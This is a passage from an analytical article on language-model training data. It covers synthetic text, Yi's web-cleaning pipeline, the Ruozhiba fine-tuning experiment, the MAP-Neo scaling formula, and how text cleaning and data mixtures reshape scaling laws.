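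The best share of synthetic text also limits how much it can enlarge the training set. If 30 per cent of the set is synthetic, 100 trillion tokens of human text would give a total of about 143 trillion, far short of a tenfold increase. Synthetic text helps mostly by being easier to learn from.

Kang and colleagues saw no sign of model collapse with rewritten pages, but synthetic textbooks produced the pattern that the theory predicts. They tested only one generation, so it remains unclear whether repeated rounds would cause collapse. Text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better training material than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its encyclopaedia-style rewrites were consistently worse.

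### Recombined concepts

Rewriting a page keeps its subject, so the supply of pages still limits the variety of the rewritten text. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, tried to get around this with SynthLLM. They selected about 520,000 mathematical documents from the web and had a language model list the topics and concepts in each. They linked concepts that appear in the same document, producing a network of about 32,000 topics and 200,000 concepts. A random walk through the network picks a combination, and a model writes a new question that uses it, with the two closest documents as references. Another model, specialised in mathematics, writes the answer.

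Recombining concepts produced more variety than rewriting did. In a test with only 2,000 source documents, the gains from rewritten questions levelled off as the team generated more of them, but questions from recombined concepts were still improving the model at 150 per document.

The team fine-tuned existing Llama models on up to 7.4 million questions and answers, about 4.5 billion tokens, and measured the share of correct answers on the MATH competition problems. They fitted the error rate with

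$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $D$ is the amount of synthetic data and $D_l$ stands for what the model had already learned about mathematics in pretraining. In the table below, only the first column of scores comes from a real training run. The others are predictions from the formula.

| Model | 4.5 billion tokens (measured) | 50 billion | 300 billion | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
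| 3 billion parameters | 60.0% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 71.3% | 78.6% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

Qin and colleagues concluded that gains fade after about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft Research Asia's *SynthLLM*, a summary for general readers, presents this plateau as a finding, but it is extrapolated to 67 times the team's largest dataset. The formula also predicts that the smaller model will overtake the larger one by a trillion tokens, which is hard to believe and suggests that the formula is unreliable so far beyond the data. The experiment does establish that performance improved predictably up to 4.5 billion tokens.

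Even that result concerns fine-tuning, and the team had not yet tried the method in pretraining. The training questions and tests were also all mathematical, so the scores don't measure other abilities. *BeyondWeb*, a paper on synthetic data for pretraining with trillions of tokens, comes closer to what a large laboratory needs. It starts from the premise that adding more text eventually brings diminishing returns, and it reports faster training than with existing datasets.

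ByteDance Seed also aims to use large-scale synthetic data to get past the slow growth of natural text, according to its research page, which lists papers up to August 2025. This is the team's aim, not a statement by Huang. For code, Seed plans to run programs and learn from the results, which would turn compute into training material that the web does not contain. Running a program also exposes many of its mistakes, a check that the generated textbooks lacked. Villalobos and colleagues saw the most promise for synthetic data in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can verify the answer, and were less sure that the success would carry over to ordinary language.

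## How data quality and mixture shape what a model can do

At the May 2024 briefing, Huang attributed 01.AI's progress partly to its long work on data quality. He did not describe that work, but a technical report he had co-written two months earlier explains much of it.

Lee, not Huang, brought up the data mixture in the briefing. A reporter asked how a company with a twentieth of Google's computing power could keep up. According to the Wenxuecity transcript, Lee replied that a model's performance depends on more than algorithms, and he named the proportions of the data as one example. Huang came closest to the subject when he said his data team looked for unusual sources to make the data better and more diverse.

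### How 01.AI cleaned its text

*Yi* (Young, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a technical report that lists Wenhao Huang of 01.AI among its 30 authors, all of whom "contributed equally".

The raw data was web pages from Common Crawl. Existing software identified the language of each page and calculated its perplexity, $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss of a simple language model on that page. Text that is hard to predict has a high perplexity.

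The team then applied fixed rules to remove pages that came from blocklisted sites, were garbled, had too many symbols or broken lines, or repeated the same phrases. It set the thresholds using statistics on large samples, and anonymised personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

Rules of this kind miss a lot, especially in the Chinese part of Common Crawl, which contains a high share of pornography and gambling. The remaining pages therefore went through four automatic scorers:

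- The perplexity scorer discarded pages far above the average.
- The quality scorer, a classifier trained to favour pages resembling Wikipedia, discarded those that fell short.
- The coherence scorer found pages made up of unrelated sentences, which the team split up or removed.
- The safety scorer removed violence, pornography and political propaganda.

Next, the team grouped the surviving pages by meaning and labelled the groups for quality. It dropped the pages it judged poor and used the labels to help decide the mixture.

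Deduplication came after the filters. Two pages can be nearly the same without matching exactly, for example when a news story appears on two sites with different menus. A common measure treats each page as a set of short word sequences, $A$ and $B$, and calculates

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long. A method called MinHash reduces each page to a short list of numbers, and the share of numbers on which two lists agree gives an estimate of $J$. The team removed near-duplicate pages this way and then searched for identical passages within and across the remaining pages. Finally, it sorted pages by topic and kept only a sample of the less useful ones, mostly advertisements.

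The pipeline produced 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. Young and colleagues write that it removed a much larger share of text than earlier public pipelines, and that they preferred 3 trillion well-cleaned tokens to 10 trillion with little filtering. They limited Yi-34B to 34 billion parameters so that a compressed version would fit on a consumer graphics card, and used extra text to make up for the smaller size. They trained it on about 90 tokens per parameter, against the usual 20, and thought it would have kept improving with more.

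For fine-tuning, the team used fewer than 10,000 dialogues, few enough for engineers to check and revise every one. In early tests, this set gave better results than public sets with several hundred thousand entries. Its small size also let the team experiment with the mixture. For each ability, such as mathematics or creative writing, they tried including all of the examples, half, a quarter and so on down to one sixty-fourth.

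### Whether cleaner text made the difference

Young and colleagues attribute Yi's performance mainly to data quality, but they don't report pretraining the same model on less carefully cleaned text, which would be needed to show this. Instead they compare Yi with other companies' models. Yi-34B scored 76.3 on MMLU, while Falcon-180B, which is five times larger, scored 70.4. They describe Falcon's text as "presumably" of lower quality. Elsewhere in the report they credit Yi's gains to the amount of text, since earlier models had usually trained on 2 trillion tokens or fewer. Both quality and quantity may have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

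Size mattered too. Yi-6B, trained on the same text as Yi-34B, scored 13 points lower on MMLU.

The report does compare datasets directly for fine-tuning. As the team added examples, users' preference for the model rose faster with 01.AI's own data than with UltraChat, a large public set of dialogues. This supports Huang's emphasis on quality, but only for fine-tuning, the last and smallest part of training.

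### The joke forum

Ruozhiba (弱智吧, roughly "the moron forum") is a Chinese message board for puns, reversed causes and effects, and questions with a logical trap. At the briefing, a reporter mentioned that training Yi-34B on its posts had worked remarkably well and asked whether 01.AI would look for other unusual sources. Huang said the idea came from 01.AI and an intern there had done the work with several research institutions. He presented it as an example of the data team's search for high-quality, diverse data.

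Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) report the experiment in *COIG-CQIA*, which lists Wenhao Huang of 01.AI as a co-author. It concerns fine-tuning, not pretraining. The researchers used the titles of the forum's 500 most popular threads as questions. They removed titles that were toxic or unanswerable, which left 240 questions with answers written by people or by GPT-4. They built similar datasets from other Chinese sources, fine-tuned a separate copy of Yi on each dataset, and had GPT-4 grade the copies on a range of tasks.

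| Fine-tuning source | Yi-6B, average score | Yi-34B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ruozhiba | 53.6 | 76.9 |
| Zhihu (questions and answers) | 35.0 | 69.1 |
| School and university exams | 54.9 | 66.2 |
| SegmentFault (programming) | 23.7 | 60.7 |
| Selection from all sources | 64.2 | 61.9 |

The larger model scored highest on average, and on eight of the ten kinds of task, including programming, when it was trained on data from the joke forum. Bai and colleagues suggest that the forum's trick questions improve logical reasoning.

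The grading may explain the result. GPT-4 wrote at least some of the Ruozhiba answers, whereas many of the other sources used text that people had posted online. A model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers will tend to write like GPT-4, and GPT-4 may then give it higher marks. Huang had warned at the briefing that GPT-4 has preferences as a judge. The table also omits Yi without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much any source helped. A fair test would compare Ruozhiba with 240 ordinary questions answered by GPT-4.

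The result gives some support to Huang's interest in unusual sources, because an obvious quality filter, such as one that favours pages resembling Wikipedia, might well have excluded this joke forum.

### The MAP-Neo formula

In *MAP-Neo*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2024) proposed changing the standard scaling formula after it underestimated how much their model would improve. MAP-Neo is a Chinese and English model with about 7 billion parameters, and its developers published the training text and code. They list Huang as one of four advisers and credit the scaling work to other people, so the formula is weak evidence of his views.

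The team trained models of 250, 460 and 980 million parameters on a trillion tokens. From these it predicted the loss of a 7.8-billion-parameter model over 3.07 trillion tokens. Late in training, the large model's loss fell faster than the standard formula allowed, so the team subtracted an extra term:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E - d\,\log D$$

The fitted $d$ was usually between 0.01 and 0.03. If the logarithm is natural, the new term lowers the loss by a further 0.02 to 0.07 with every tenfold increase in text, however much text the model has already been trained on. The extra data Huang expected in 2024 would then lower the loss more than the standard formula predicts. The new formula must eventually fail, because it has no lower limit and loss can't go below zero. Zhang and colleagues accept this, but argue that its values stay reasonable up to hundreds of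 trillions of tokens.

In the next table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in loss that a formula explains, and the Huber error measures how far its predictions are from the observed loss.

| Formula | $R^2$, small models | $R^2$, large model | Huber error, small models | Huber error, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| MAP-Neo | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

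The new formula predicts the large model better on both measures. It predicted a final loss of 0.662, and the actual loss was 0.659. But its Huber error on the small models is worse, which is odd because the new formula becomes the standard one when $d = 0$. If the team chose the constants to minimise this error, the new formula should do at least as well on the models used to fit it. The fitting program may have stopped too early, as DeepMind's did for Chinchilla.

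It's also unclear whether clean data caused the faster fall. The new formula fitted DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model better than the standard one did, but the standard formula worked well for OLMo, an English model. Zhang and colleagues point out that MAP-Neo and DeepSeek used more Chinese, code and filtered text than OLMo, so the cause could be the mixture as much as the cleaning. The learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, is another possible cause. The team lowered it throughout the main run, which alone tends to make loss drop faster near the end.

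### What cleaning does to the scaling curve

To find out what cleaning does, researchers have to keep the model design fixed and change only the text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, did this on a large scale. They made 23 versions of the same Common Crawl text, a collection they call QualityPajama, and trained more than 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They then fitted the standard formula separately to each version. Each row of this table adds one cleaning step to the row above:

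| Training text | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-perplexity pages | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Badly formatted pages removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Cleaning changed every constant, sometimes for the worse. A higher exponent, $\alpha$ or $\beta$, makes the extra loss shrink faster as the model or dataset grows, while a higher coefficient, $A$ or $B$, makes that loss start larger. Removing offensive pages raised $\alpha$ a good deal but also made $A$ six times larger. Over the whole sequence of cleaning steps, $B$ fell by a factor of ten and $\beta$ declined, so the extra loss started lower with the cleaner text but shrank more slowly as the dataset grew.

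The curves for different versions therefore cross, and the best text for a small model may not be the best for a large one. This fits Huang's account of a company that kept working on its data while it scaled up. The ideal number of tokens per parameter also varies between versions, by a factor of up to 182 at the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1, so the rule of 20 seems to hold only for particular datasets.

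Some plausible signs of quality were useless for choosing training data. PageRank, Google's old measure of how many important pages link to a page, correlated with better text, but keeping only high-ranking pages worked no better than keeping every page. Pages missing from the ranking gave better results, probably because they were newer.

Deduplication gave the largest gains. Ardalani and colleagues estimate that removing exact duplicates, which kept 83 per cent of the text, let models reach the same loss with a hundredth of the compute. When they also removed pages with a similarity of 0.7 or more, they estimate a 300-fold reduction in compute, which they describe as ten times better than exact deduplication. These figures don't agree, since ten times better than a 100-fold reduction would be 1,000-fold, although the reduction may depend on where along the curves it is measured.

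A bigger reason to distrust these multiples is that an $E$ of 0.05 implies a perfect model would give the right next token a probability of about 95 per cent, and human writing isn't that predictable. Ardalani and colleagues found the same problem in 59 per cent of their combinations of training and test text, where the fitted $E$ was below 0.1. They blame a shortage of large runs and differences between the training and test text. A more stable fitting method gave them the same general trends, so deduplication very probably helps a lot. But the largest runs in this part of the study used at most about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so a 100-fold saving at the scale of a commercial model is a guess.

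### What the mixture changes

01.AI's own models give a good example of how much the mixture matters. The company had deliberately left much of the available mathematics and code out of Yi's pretraining, expecting to add those skills later. To make Yi-9B, it copied 16 of the 32 layers in Yi-6B and trained the enlarged model on about 800 billion more tokens. Around 70 per cent of that text was newly collected and carefully selected, and the last stage contained more code. Young and colleagues report these scores, where HumanEval is a set of programming problems:

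| Model | HumanEval (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 15.9 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Yi-9B before further training | 12.8 | 31.3 | 63.0 |
| Yi-9B after further training | 39.0 | 52.3 | 68.4 |
| Yi-34B | 23.2 | 67.2 | 76.3 |

The extra layers alone did not improve the model. After further training, Yi-9B wrote much better code than a model almost four times its size, but remained well behind it on school mathematics and general knowledge. The change in data mixture is the most likely cause, since more text of the same kind would be unlikely to produce such an uneven result, but the team also changed the amount and quality of the text.

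MAP-Neo shows how easily other changes can obscure the effect of adding more code. Its developers raised the share of code from 14.8 to 17.0 per cent in the last phase of pretraining, and the HumanEval score rose from about 9 to 24 per cent. But they had also added a lot of instruction data and fixed a fault that had been deleting indentation from code.

QualityPajama includes a cleaner test that mixed ordinary web text with pages a model had rewritten as questions and answers. The constants that Ardalani and colleagues fitted to each mixture can be used to calculate the loss when a compute budget is split in the best way between model size and amount of text. The larger budget below is Llama 3.1's.

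| Share of rewritten text | Predicted loss at $10^{21}$ operations | Predicted loss at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 1.79 |
| One third | 3.1 | 1.65 |
| Two thirds | 2.9 | 1.70 |
| All | 3.1 | 1.68 |

The best mixture is two-thirds rewritten text at the small budget and one-third at the large one. The two-thirds mixture improves faster at first but has a higher loss floor, with an $E$ of 1.53 against 1.41. The differences in the last column are small, and that budget is more than 9,000 times larger than that of any run used to predict them. The change in ranking agrees with what Kang and colleagues found for high shares of synthetic text in larger models, but the large gap between the first and last rows at the small budget conflicts with their result for rewritten text alone.

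If the best mixture changes with scale, a company can't choose it from one set of small training runs. Huang did not say whether 01.AI used its scaling experiments to set the proportions of its pretraining text.
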